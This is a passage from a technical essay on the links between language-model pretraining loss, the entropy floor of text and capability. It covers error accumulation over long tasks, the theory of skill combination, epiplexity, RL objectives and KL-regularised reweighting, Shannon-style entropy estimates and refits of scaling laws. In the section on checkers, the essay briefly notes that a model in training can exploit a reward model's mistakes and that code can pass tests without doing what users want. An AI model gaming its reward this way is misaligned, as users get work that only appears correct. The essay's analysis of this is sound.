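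Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To measure execution alone, they gave the models both the plan and the facts. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. At every turn it got one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models made no mistakes on the first step, so they would have scored the same on a one-step test. But the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than the smaller ones. Even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

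Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula p^n assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models conversation histories with a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

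These experiments support the step from accuracy to task length, but they don't connect either to pretraining loss, which Sinha and colleagues did not measure. The models that lasted longest were those trained with RL to reason, so lower loss is at most part of the explanation.

When a step has only one right answer, its entropy is zero and all of the loss on it is reducible. In theory, the chance of finishing n such steps is e^(−n × loss per step), so the task length a model finishes half the time is ln 2 divided by the loss per step, and halving that loss doubles the length. If capability means the logarithm of task length, and if the loss on these steps falls in proportion to the average reducible loss, then capability = a − b × log(L − E). Under this formula, pretraining keeps improving capability as the loss L nears its floor E.

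However, under the same formula, capability keeps growing, but the gains look modest for the computation they require. Halving the average reducible loss would double the length of feasible tasks, but by the Chinchilla estimates it takes roughly a hundred times the computation. Making tasks ten times longer would mean cutting that loss to a tenth, which takes millions of times the computation. A small fall in average loss can bring a large gain in task length only if the loss on the decisive steps falls much faster than the average. This is possible because rare tokens contribute little to the average, but that doesn't show that it happens in training.

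### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive a model's abilities from its reducible loss, which they call excess loss. In their theory, each piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a long list, such as arithmetic, irony or working out what a pronoun refers to. Fill-in-the-blank questions test whether a model has understood the text, and they assume that the model's error rate on these questions closely tracks its excess loss.

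Suppose a model fails on a share θ of the pieces. Arora and Goyal prove that, because the skills are scattered among the pieces at random, the failure rate for most skills is not much above θ. They then join m random pieces into a longer one. A model fails on the longer piece only if it fails on at least one of its parts, so its failure rate is at most m × θ. If θ is 4%, the failure rate for pairs is at most 8%. If a bigger model halves θ to 2%, the failure rate for groups of four is also at most 8%.

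Each time the excess loss halves, the model should be able to combine twice as many skills with the same success, for example handling sets of eight as well as it previously handled sets of four. A list of 1,000 skills has more than 10^19 possible sets of eight, far too many for any training set to cover. A model that copes with most of them must be combining skills that it learned separately. This relates a fall in loss to the number of skills a model can combine, which a percentage alone does not, and it explains how a model could gain abilities that nobody taught it directly.

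Much of the result follows directly from the assumption that comprehension errors fall with the excess loss. If a model lowers its loss mainly by learning more surnames, its comprehension error rate θ need not change, and the result doesn't show that it can combine more skills. Skills in real text are also unlikely to occur at random, since irony and arithmetic seldom appear in the same paragraph. And the number of skills a model can combine again only doubles with each halving of the excess loss, which takes a lot of compute.

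### Structure and noise

All of these arguments treat the loss as what remains to be learned plus an entropy that no predictor can learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that ordinary entropy assumes a predictor with unlimited computation. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a small secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. The seed determines every digit, so the string has very little ordinary entropy. But with a strong generator, no practical predictor without the seed can do noticeably better than chance.

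Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a limit on computation. Take every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, and choose the one that minimises

size of the program in bits + expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it

The size of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and it measures the structure a limited observer can learn. The number of bits in the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks like noise to that observer. A file of random passwords has a lot of noise and almost no structure. Very repetitive code has little of either. The source code of an elaborate algorithm has a lot of structure, some of which a model may be able to reuse on other material.

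A training run gives a rough way to measure this. Greene describes how two computers can exchange a dataset by starting with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each batch of text with its current model, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in exactly the same way. Their models stay identical, so the sender never has to transmit the weights. The total number of bits sent is the area under the training loss curve, plus a small constant for the program. In their simple estimate, Finzi and colleagues count the part of this area above the final loss as epiplexity and the rest, the final loss multiplied by the number of tokens, as noise.

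Measured this way, small gains late in training look much bigger. Suppose a model has trained on 10 trillion tokens and further training lowers its loss by another 0.01 nats per token. Over the tokens already seen, the area between the loss curve and the final loss grows by 0.01 × 10^13 nats, or about 18 gigabytes. By this estimate, a drop in loss that would be hard to see on a chart can correspond to a large amount of learned structure.

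Under this definition, the loss curve for a particular kind of model may flatten well above the entropy of the text, because what is noise to one observer may be structure to another with more computation. A limited observer may also learn things that the source never used. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn cells in a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computation would just run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning to recognise the moving shapes that form and how they interact. Finzi and colleagues use this example to argue against the common view that a model that learns to match its data can't acquire more than went into producing that data.

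Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee better results on any particular new task. A long list of birthplaces would add to epiplexity if the same facts recurred in the text, because storing them would let the model encode the text in fewer bits. So the 18 gigabytes might contain a better grasp of cause and effect or just memorized facts.

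In one experiment, they presented the same data in different orders and found that some orders increased both the structure learned and the performance on unfamiliar tasks, while making the training loss worse. If this happens often in large training runs, a more capable model can have a higher loss, and neither total nor reducible loss reliably indicates capability.

### Gains close to an unknown floor

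The newest support for the importance of small loss gains comes from Pachocki's post of November 2026. 杨 paraphrases it in Chinese as saying that the closer a model gets to the theoretical limit, the more a tiny fall in loss will bring a huge leap in intelligence, though Pachocki's own wording may be more cautious. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that Pachocki also acknowledges the minimum possible loss on OpenAI's test data is unknown.

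The logarithmic formula shows why small reductions in loss might bring large capability gains. Under capability = a − b × log(L − E), where L is the loss and E is its entropy floor, reducing the gap to the floor from 0.10 to 0.09 nats adds 0.105b to capability. Reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.693b, more than six times as much for the same fall in loss. But the second reduction also takes far more computation, so capability might not rise any faster per unit of computation, even though it rises faster per nat.

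Not knowing the floor also makes the claim hard to test. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.75 removes half of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.70, but only a ninth if the floor is 0.35. People can therefore always explain a surprising jump in ability afterwards by supposing that the floor was close. A prediction would be better evidence. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

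Small loss gains are also hard to measure. If the most valuable ones lower the loss by only a ten-thousandth of a nat per token, researchers need a very large test set to detect them. Suppose the difference between two models' surprisals varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Even if the tokens were independent, it would take about 100 million of them to distinguish an average difference of 0.0001 nats from chance. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its own held-out dataset is small. This is a problem for Pachocki, who wants developers to use the loss as a common measure of progress, because the measured loss becomes a worse guide to capability the more capability depends on tiny changes in loss.

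The rare tokens may also be mostly trivia. If names make up 0.5% of a text and a model learns to raise the probability of the right name from 1% to 81%, the average loss falls by 0.022 nats, exactly as much as in the first example. The model would do better on tests of factual knowledge, but its reasoning might not improve. Gwern's partial answer is that memorising becomes an inefficient way to lower the loss. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, but it can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough data, learning the general method works better. That is plausible for arithmetic and perhaps for much of logic. But no general method gives a singer's birthplace, so a bigger model lowers its loss on such facts only by memorising more of them.

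## The case that reinforcement learning is not bound by the entropy of text

If pretraining brought a model's loss down to the entropy floor, developers could still train the model with RL. RL has a different objective, and the entropy of human text doesn't appear in it.

### Predicting text and earning reward

The difference is clearest with the two objectives side by side. Write x for a prompt, y for a complete output, P(y|x) for the probability that people would write y, π(y|x) for the probability that the model would, and r(x,y) for the reward. (The letter π stands for "policy", the RL term for a rule that chooses actions.) For each prompt,

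pretraining maximises Σ P(y|x) log π(y|x)

RL maximises Σ π(y|x) r(x,y)

The pretraining sum is minus the loss, so it cannot exceed minus the entropy of the text. The RL sum is the expected reward, and it doesn't contain P. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), all RL methods that use automatic checkers maximise expected reward. If a correct output earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the maximum is 1 for every prompt that has a correct answer, however random human writing is.

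Suppose the same puzzle keeps coming up on a web forum, where 60% of replies give a tempting wrong answer and 40% give the right one. A model that predicts the forum perfectly assigns those probabilities to the two answers. Developers then train the model with RL, using a checker that has the solution, until it answers correctly 99% of the time.

| Model | Right answers | Loss on the forum's replies | Entropy of the model's own replies |
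|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 40% | 0.67 nats | 0.67 nats |
| After RL | 99% | 2.77 nats | 0.06 nats |

A model that predicts the forum's text as well as possible has reached the entropy floor, but it still gets the puzzle wrong more than half the time. Reinforcement learning makes it much better at the puzzle, even though it becomes much worse at predicting the forum's text.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar loss of predictive ability in real models. It studied versions of Llama 2 and OLMo tuned with RLHF, a form of RL in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. On nine collections of text, the tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models, even on chat data much like the data used for tuning. The gap remained after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the text being predicted. Li and colleagues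 suggest that the trade-off may be fundamental, because a model that writes a long, coherent answer has to make its own later words predictable, while a predictor has to allow for everything a person might write next. These are fairly old models tuned for preferences, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

Published losses don't include this deterioration, or any benefit from RL, because developers measure them on the base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scores 137. Mowshowitz concludes from the same loss figures that OpenAI's progress between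 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The models differ in more than their RL, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with a ceiling set by pretraining loss alone.

### Where the new information comes from

A model trained on its own outputs can still learn something new from a checker. In the forum example, the text favours the wrong answer, and the checker supplies the information about which answer is right.

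*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists three kinds of automatic check: comparing an output with a known solution, running program tests, and confirming that the output obeys a stated constraint, such as a required format. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens. When the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a verdict carries about 0.0015 bits on average, because failure is almost certain. RL is therefore a slow way to acquire facts, but a few bits can be very valuable if they show which of several methods works.

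An environment, such as a computer on which the model can run commands, supplies more information. When the model writes and runs a program, the error message or result is text that no training document contained. The model can use it in the next step, and later training can reward the habits that led to useful results.

The model's own search can also produce something new. If it tries 1,000 approaches to a problem and one works, training can make that approach more likely next time. This search can add information as Finzi and colleagues define it, because their definition accounts for the observer's limited computation. If those limits are ignored, the search adds no information, because the problem already determined the solution. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work out those moves just by reading the rules.

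DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program then explored how the game might continue after the promising moves, and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict who eventually won, then repeated the process with the improved network. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

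DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. In Go, at least, the randomness of human play did not limit how well a program could play.

Go is an unusually favourable case for reinforcement learning. Its rules provide a perfect simulator and determine the result of every game exactly. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength, so even when both players move at random, one of them wins and there is something to learn from. A language model that wrote tokens at random would almost never solve a maths problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token solution is 1 in 10^100. Language-model RL therefore starts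 from a pretrained model, which already writes sensible attempts.

Many tasks also lack a reliable checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, recommends programmed checks wherever a task allows them, because they use few resources and give the same result every time. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so developers use a second model trained on human judgements, and the model in training can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Programmed checks have gaps too, since a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan warns that heavy optimisation can magnify a flaw in a single one. So RL has limits of its own, which depend on how well the reward matches the task.

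### The case that RL only reweights the base model

The opposing view is that RL draws out abilities the base model already has. Pachocki describes other methods as "harnessing" the intelligence from pretraining and, in *An Alien Mind*, describes OpenAI's early work on reasoning models as "unlocking" the ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. Both descriptions fit this view. The mathematics of a common kind of RL makes it precise.

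Pure reward maximisation allows a model to put all its probability on a single high-scoring output. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, they maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀ is the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum after β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the base model, so the method is called KL-regularised RL.

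*EXACT* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant to fix later. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = (r(y) + λ − β)/β

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) × e^((λ − β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every output, so it must equal 1/Z, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one:

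π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave for any positive β, so it has only one maximum, where the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that the optimal policy for RL with a KL penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or a checker, although practical algorithms only approximate it. An output with zero prior probability stays at zero. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so if the base model writes a clumsy correct proof 100 times as often as an elegant one, the tuned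 model will too.

Now let β be 0.1, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. RL multiplies the probability of every successful output by e^10, or about 22,026, before the division by Z. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the new success rate is

22,026p / (22,026p + 1 − p)

| Success rate of the base model | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
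| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% |

Reinforcement learning can take a model from solving a problem in about 1 in 10,000 attempts to solving it most of the time, but it makes almost no practical difference if the model starts at 1 in a trillion.

The exact cut-off depends on β, which developers choose. With β at 0.03, the same formula raises a success rate of 1 in a trillion to 99.7%, and some methods omit the penalty. Mroueh analyses GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO generates a group of attempts at each problem and divides the rewards by their spread within the group, which gives rare successes extra weight. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a success counts for about 100 times as much as in the plain formula, and the idealised optimum is a success rate close to 100%.

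That calculation averages over every possible output, but real training uses a limited number of samples. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. At 1 in a trillion, an even chance of at least one success would take almost 700 billion attempts. I think this obstacle is the strongest part of the reweighting view, and weakening the penalty doesn't remove it.

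A standard language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it gives some probability to every possible text, including a proof of any theorem that has one. Saying that reinforcement learning "only reweights" outputs is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, since reweighting could in principle produce any of these texts. The disagreement is about how improbable a successful output can be before training can't realistically find it.

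Training in stages can reach much less probable successes. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a trillion attempts. But if developers can set and check each step as a separate exercise, RL with β = 0.1 raises the success rate on each step to 99.96%, and the model then gets all 12 right 99.5% of the time. This assumes that what the model learns from the exercises carries over to the full problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RL improves simple skills until the model can combine them in ways the base model could not. Other researchers conclude from their experiments that RL mostly amplifies existing abilities.

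The probability the base model gives to successful outputs limits what RL can reach in practice, rather than the entropy floor, and better pretraining can raise that probability. A success rate of 1 in a trillion corresponds to a surprisal of 27.6 nats, and 1 in 10,000 to 9.2. If success depends on one 1,000-token solution, lowering the loss on those tokens by 0.018 nats each is enough to raise the success rate from the first figure to the second. A small gain in pretraining could therefore bring a problem within reach of RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports a similar view from Kaplan, that a model's loss tends to indicate a minimum level of capability but not a maximum.

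### Three meanings of entropy

Researchers use the word "entropy" for three quantities that are easy to confuse in this debate. The forum example has a value for each.

| Entropy | Whose probabilities it uses | Value in the forum example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the text | The people who wrote it | 0.67 nats, before and after RL | The lowest possible loss |
| Of the model's outputs | The finished model | 0.06 nats | How varied its answers are |
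| Of the policy during RL | The model at a given moment in training | Falls from 0.67 to 0.06 nats | How many different approaches it still tries |

A model's outputs can have far less entropy than human text without its loss on human text falling below the floor. In the forum example, RL lowered the entropy of the model's replies but raised its loss. Li and colleagues also found low-entropy outputs in their RLHF models. On text the models had generated themselves, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. In a typical set of 100 answers to the same prompt, about 60 shared the same phrase of roughly ten words.

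The entropy of the policy matters because RL learns by comparing different attempts. If the model settles on one approach too early, every attempt in a group is nearly the same, so they all pass or all fail. Training then stalls, perhaps far below the best possible score. DeepMind met a related problem with the original AlphaGo, where a network trained with RL usually beat the one trained on human moves, but the search worked better with suggestions from the human-trained network, probably because they were more varied. Developers can respond by rewarding variety or by keeping the KL penalty. This kind of plateau comes from the training method and doesn't show that the loss has reached the entropy of text.

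### Reasoning before answering

Models can also improve without any change in their measured loss by writing out their reasoning before they answer. A language model runs its network once for each token, and the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in a single pass. To complete "47 × 86 =" directly, it has to do the whole multiplication before writing the first digit. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add them to get 4,042. Each extra token gives it another pass through the network, with the earlier results available as input.

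A base model's loss doesn't reflect the benefit of reasoning before answering, because the test text is fixed. If a held-out document contains "47 × 86 = 4,042", developers score the probability the model gives to 4,042 straight after the equals sign, without letting it work through the multiplication first. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. RL makes this reasoning more useful by rewarding working that leads to correct answers, but developers measure the base model's loss before that training.

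Reasoning adds computation, but it cannot supply facts that are missing from both the prompt and the model, such as the colleague's whim in Majumdar's meeting-room example. It can help with tasks that Majumdar assigns a ceiling of 1, such as arithmetic, proofs and fully specified programs, which are also among the easiest to check.

Developers could measure a different loss by letting a model reason privately before it predicts each token of a document. That would probably lower the loss on tokens like 4,042, which have no entropy but take work to predict, though it could not take the average loss below the entropy of the text. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's concern that a cap on pretraining loss might encourage laboratories to move next-token prediction into the RL stage, which would blur the line between the two objectives. Pretraining can also replace some written reasoning. OpenAI has found that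 its models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their pretraining loss has fallen.

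## Where the floor lies and how close models are to it

The entropy floor determines how much further pretraining can reduce loss. A model's loss on unseen text is an upper bound on the floor, but it doesn't give a lower bound, because a better predictor might exist. Estimates below the best measured loss therefore depend on extrapolation or on assumptions about the predictor.

### Guessing and betting

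Claude Shannon made the best-known early estimate of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He reduced English to 26 letters and the space, showed people the start of a passage, and had them guess the next character until they got it right. Anyone with an exact double of the guesser could rebuild the passage from the number of guesses each character took, because a character that took three guesses must be the double's third choice. The guess counts therefore carry all the information in the text, and their entropy cannot be lower than the text's.

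Suppose people need one guess to find the next character 80% of the time, two guesses 10% of the time and three guesses 10% of the time. The entropy of those counts is 0.92 bits, which is an upper bound on the entropy of the text per character. Shannon also derived a lower bound from the least random text that could produce the same counts. In that text, the next character is certain in 70% of positions and equally likely to be any of three characters in the other 30%, so the entropy is 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits. The range is wide because guess counts depend on how someone ranks the characters, not on the probabilities they assign. The lower bound is also valid only if people rank the characters perfectly, which they don't.

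The commonly cited bounds from Shannon's experiment, for people who could see about 100 characters of context, are 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guessing with gambling in 1978. Their players divided their money among all 27 characters before each one appeared, and the stake on the correct character paid 27 to 1. A player who put half the money on the right character would multiply it by 13.5. After n characters, starting from one unit of money,

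money = 27^n × (product of the shares placed on the correct characters)

loss in bits per character = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ (money)

The shares work as probabilities, so the second line is the same loss that developers calculate for a language model. The usual figure from this work is about 1.3 bits per character. A player that good would turn one dollar into about 10^104 dollars over 100 characters. Betting removes the ambiguity of guess counts but still gives only an upper limit on the entropy, because a player with imperfect probabilities wins less.

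### Longer context lowers the floor

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's experiment with language models in place of people. They used three open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a fourth, with 1.7 billion, that they trained themselves. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the models' loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. Shannon had concluded from his results that extra context stops helping after about 100 characters. Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline comes from the text and not from one network's quirks.

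Correlations in the text itself support the same conclusion. Without using a model, Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance, and found weak but measurable dependence across thousands of characters. The dependence faded faster on Wikipedia than on C4. Models had a much higher loss on poetry, and there the loss did seem to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether these differences come from the kinds of writing or from the models' training data.

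If loss keeps falling as context grows, its floor could be zero. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fit a curve on which entropy per character shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of preceding characters. If that continued forever, a reader with enough context could predict the next character almost perfectly. The new results are consistent with a floor of zero, but the loss falls much more slowly than Hilberg's curve, and measurements at 10,000 characters can't establish the limit.

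Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, connect context length to the amount of training data. They write H(n) for the entropy of the next token given n preceding tokens, and H(∞) for the value it approaches with unlimited context. They assume that the remaining distance shrinks as a power of n:

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

They estimated γ by training models on more and more text until the loss at short contexts stopped changing. The estimates were 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for WikiText. Different network designs gave consistent values on TinyStories. With the WikiText exponent, doubling the context removes about 17% of the distance to H(∞), and halving the distance takes almost 14 times as much context.

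A model can use distant tokens only if its training data reveal how they relate to the next one. Suppose the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−β). In a training set of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of around D^(−1/2). The real correlation stands out only while it is larger than that, so the longest usable context grows as

n ∝ D^(1/(2β))

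Substituting this into the formula for H(n) gives

loss − H(∞) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, a hundredfold increase in data would make the usable context ten times longer and halve the gap between the loss and H(∞). The derivation assumes that models learn short-range patterns so quickly that distant context is what limits the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models from scratch on both datasets, and the measured exponents closely matched the predicted ones. The experiments were small and used narrow kinds of text, but the agreement is impressive because the formula has no parameters left to adjust.

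On this account, much of the loss that the Chinchilla formula attributes to limited data is due to limited usable context. It also means that a floor measured with 1,000 tokens of context doesn't apply to a model that can read 100,000. Developers can lower the floor by lengthening the context, although each added token lowers it by less.

### Why a fitted constant is not an entropy

The most quoted value for the floor is still the Chinchilla constant E, and it changed substantially when Besiroglu and colleagues checked it. They didn't have the original data, so they extracted 240 training runs from a published chart. The position of each dot gave the model's size and computation, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. Their fit to these points was

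L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

They found two faults in the published version. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping condition. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed this.

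The table shows how the correction affects the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Version of the formula | E | Predicted loss | Reducible loss | Reducible loss with ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

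The three predicted losses are within 3% of one another, but the refit removes more than a third of the apparent room for improvement and makes the remaining loss shrink faster. A curve with a higher floor can fit almost the same data if it approaches that floor more steeply, so the data constrain the loss much better than the floor. The new E has a standard error of 0.03. If the total loss is about right, a range of two standard errors either way puts the reducible loss between about 0.10 and 0.22 nats.

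The refit still supports Chinchilla's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held up under perturbations to the original analysis. A formula can be good for dividing compute between parameters and data without giving a reliable value for the entropy of text.

Better fitting doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit in four published sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu's team recovered. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set, the estimates of how much computation it would take to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread came from poor optimisation,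 since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example, estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-optimal fits, and they compute that range with a search that provably misses none of those fits.

A constant can also fit well when it is clearly not the entropy. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) fits a separate floor to the training curve of each of eight Pythia models, an open family of models that differ mainly in size. The fitted floor falls as the models get larger. The entropy of the training text doesn't depend on the model, so these floors must include each model's limits. The Chinchilla formula uses its parameter term to separate those limits from the entropy, but this works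 only if the term has the right mathematical form far beyond the data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei et al., 2025) cites evidence that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than the usual power law predicts. If so, a constant extrapolated from small models could be wrong even if it fits them perfectly.

### The gap on recent text

The most direct recent estimate of the gap comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), a study of ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are combined. The researchers needed a value for the floor to work out how much of the models' remaining error an ensemble can detect.

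They measured loss on 96 passages of English prose from web pages collected in August 2026. They kept only pages that mentioned a date between June and August, to make it less likely that the models had seen the text in training. Each model read up to 1,024 tokens per passage, and the first 64 served only as context. The best base model they tested was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, at 0.3337 nats per byte. That is 0.48 bits per byte, below the lower of Shannon's two bounds, though his players had less context and a smaller alphabet.

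They fitted the floor to much smaller models. The data came from 28 ensembles in five groups, whose members had between 70 million and about 15 billion parameters. Most ensembles contained models trained in the same way from different random starting points, and five paired Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size. For each ensemble, they split the members' average loss into three parts:

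average loss = floor + error the members share + disagreement between members

The disagreement among an ensemble's members can be measured without knowing the floor. It equals the drop in loss from pooling their predictions, corrected for the small number of members. For example, three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, and pooling their predictions lowered the loss to 0.435. At least 0.011 nats per byte of their loss was therefore reducible.

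Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a power law to the disagreement in each group and kept it fixed. They then tried many values for a floor common to all five groups, each time refitting how the shared error shrinks with model size and checking how well the total matched the measured losses. A floor of 0.3173 nats per byte fitted best. Floors from 0.2602 to 0.3519 gave a fitting error at most about 26% above the minimum, the cut-off for a nominal 95% range. The researchers capped the range at 0.3337 because the floor shouldn't be higher than a loss that DeepSeek's model had already achieved.

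| Base model | Loss in nats per byte | Reducible loss if the floor is 0.3173 | Reducible loss if the floor is 0.2602 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3952 | 0.078 | 0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.3656 | 0.048 | 0.105 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.3527 | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.3402 | 0.023 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.3337 | 0.016 | 0.074 |

With the best-fitting floor, 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is reducible (0.08 nats per token, at about 4.7 bytes per token). The reducible share rises to 22% (0.35 nats per token) with the lowest floor in the range and falls to zero with the floor at its cap.

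The cap removed part of the range the fit had allowed. Without the last two models in the table, the same analysis would have allowed GLM-4.5-Base to be almost at the floor, since its loss of 0.3527 is just above the top of the uncapped range. But Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had lower losses. A future model could likewise have a lower loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so the range still including zero reducible loss isn't much evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has reached the floor.

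The estimate of the floor also affects how much progress the models seem to have made. From Qwen2.5-72B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the total loss fell by 16%. The reducible loss fell by 79% if the floor is 0.3173, but by 46% if it is 0.2602. Under the formula capability = a − b × log(L − E), the higher floor implies a gain in capability about two and a half times as large as the lower one does.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor their paper's most important limitation. They treat the 95% figure as a sensitivity test rather than a full confidence interval because it assumes that the fitting errors are independent and roughly normal. The figure also leaves out uncertainty in the disagreement laws and the choice of passages, and any systematic error in the formula. Larger models in some groups trained on more text, so the fit can't fully separate the effects of model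 size and training data. The paper's estimates of the share of error an ensemble detects depend on the floor, but its main findings about ensemble disagreement don't.

### Different texts, tokenizers and amounts of computation

The same study gives floors for two other text collections, and the floors differ by more than most of the gaps in the table above.

| Text and context | Lowest loss measured | Floor used | Range considered |
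|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.334 | 0.317 | 0.260 to 0.334 |
| C4 web pages from 2019, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.320 to 0.417 |
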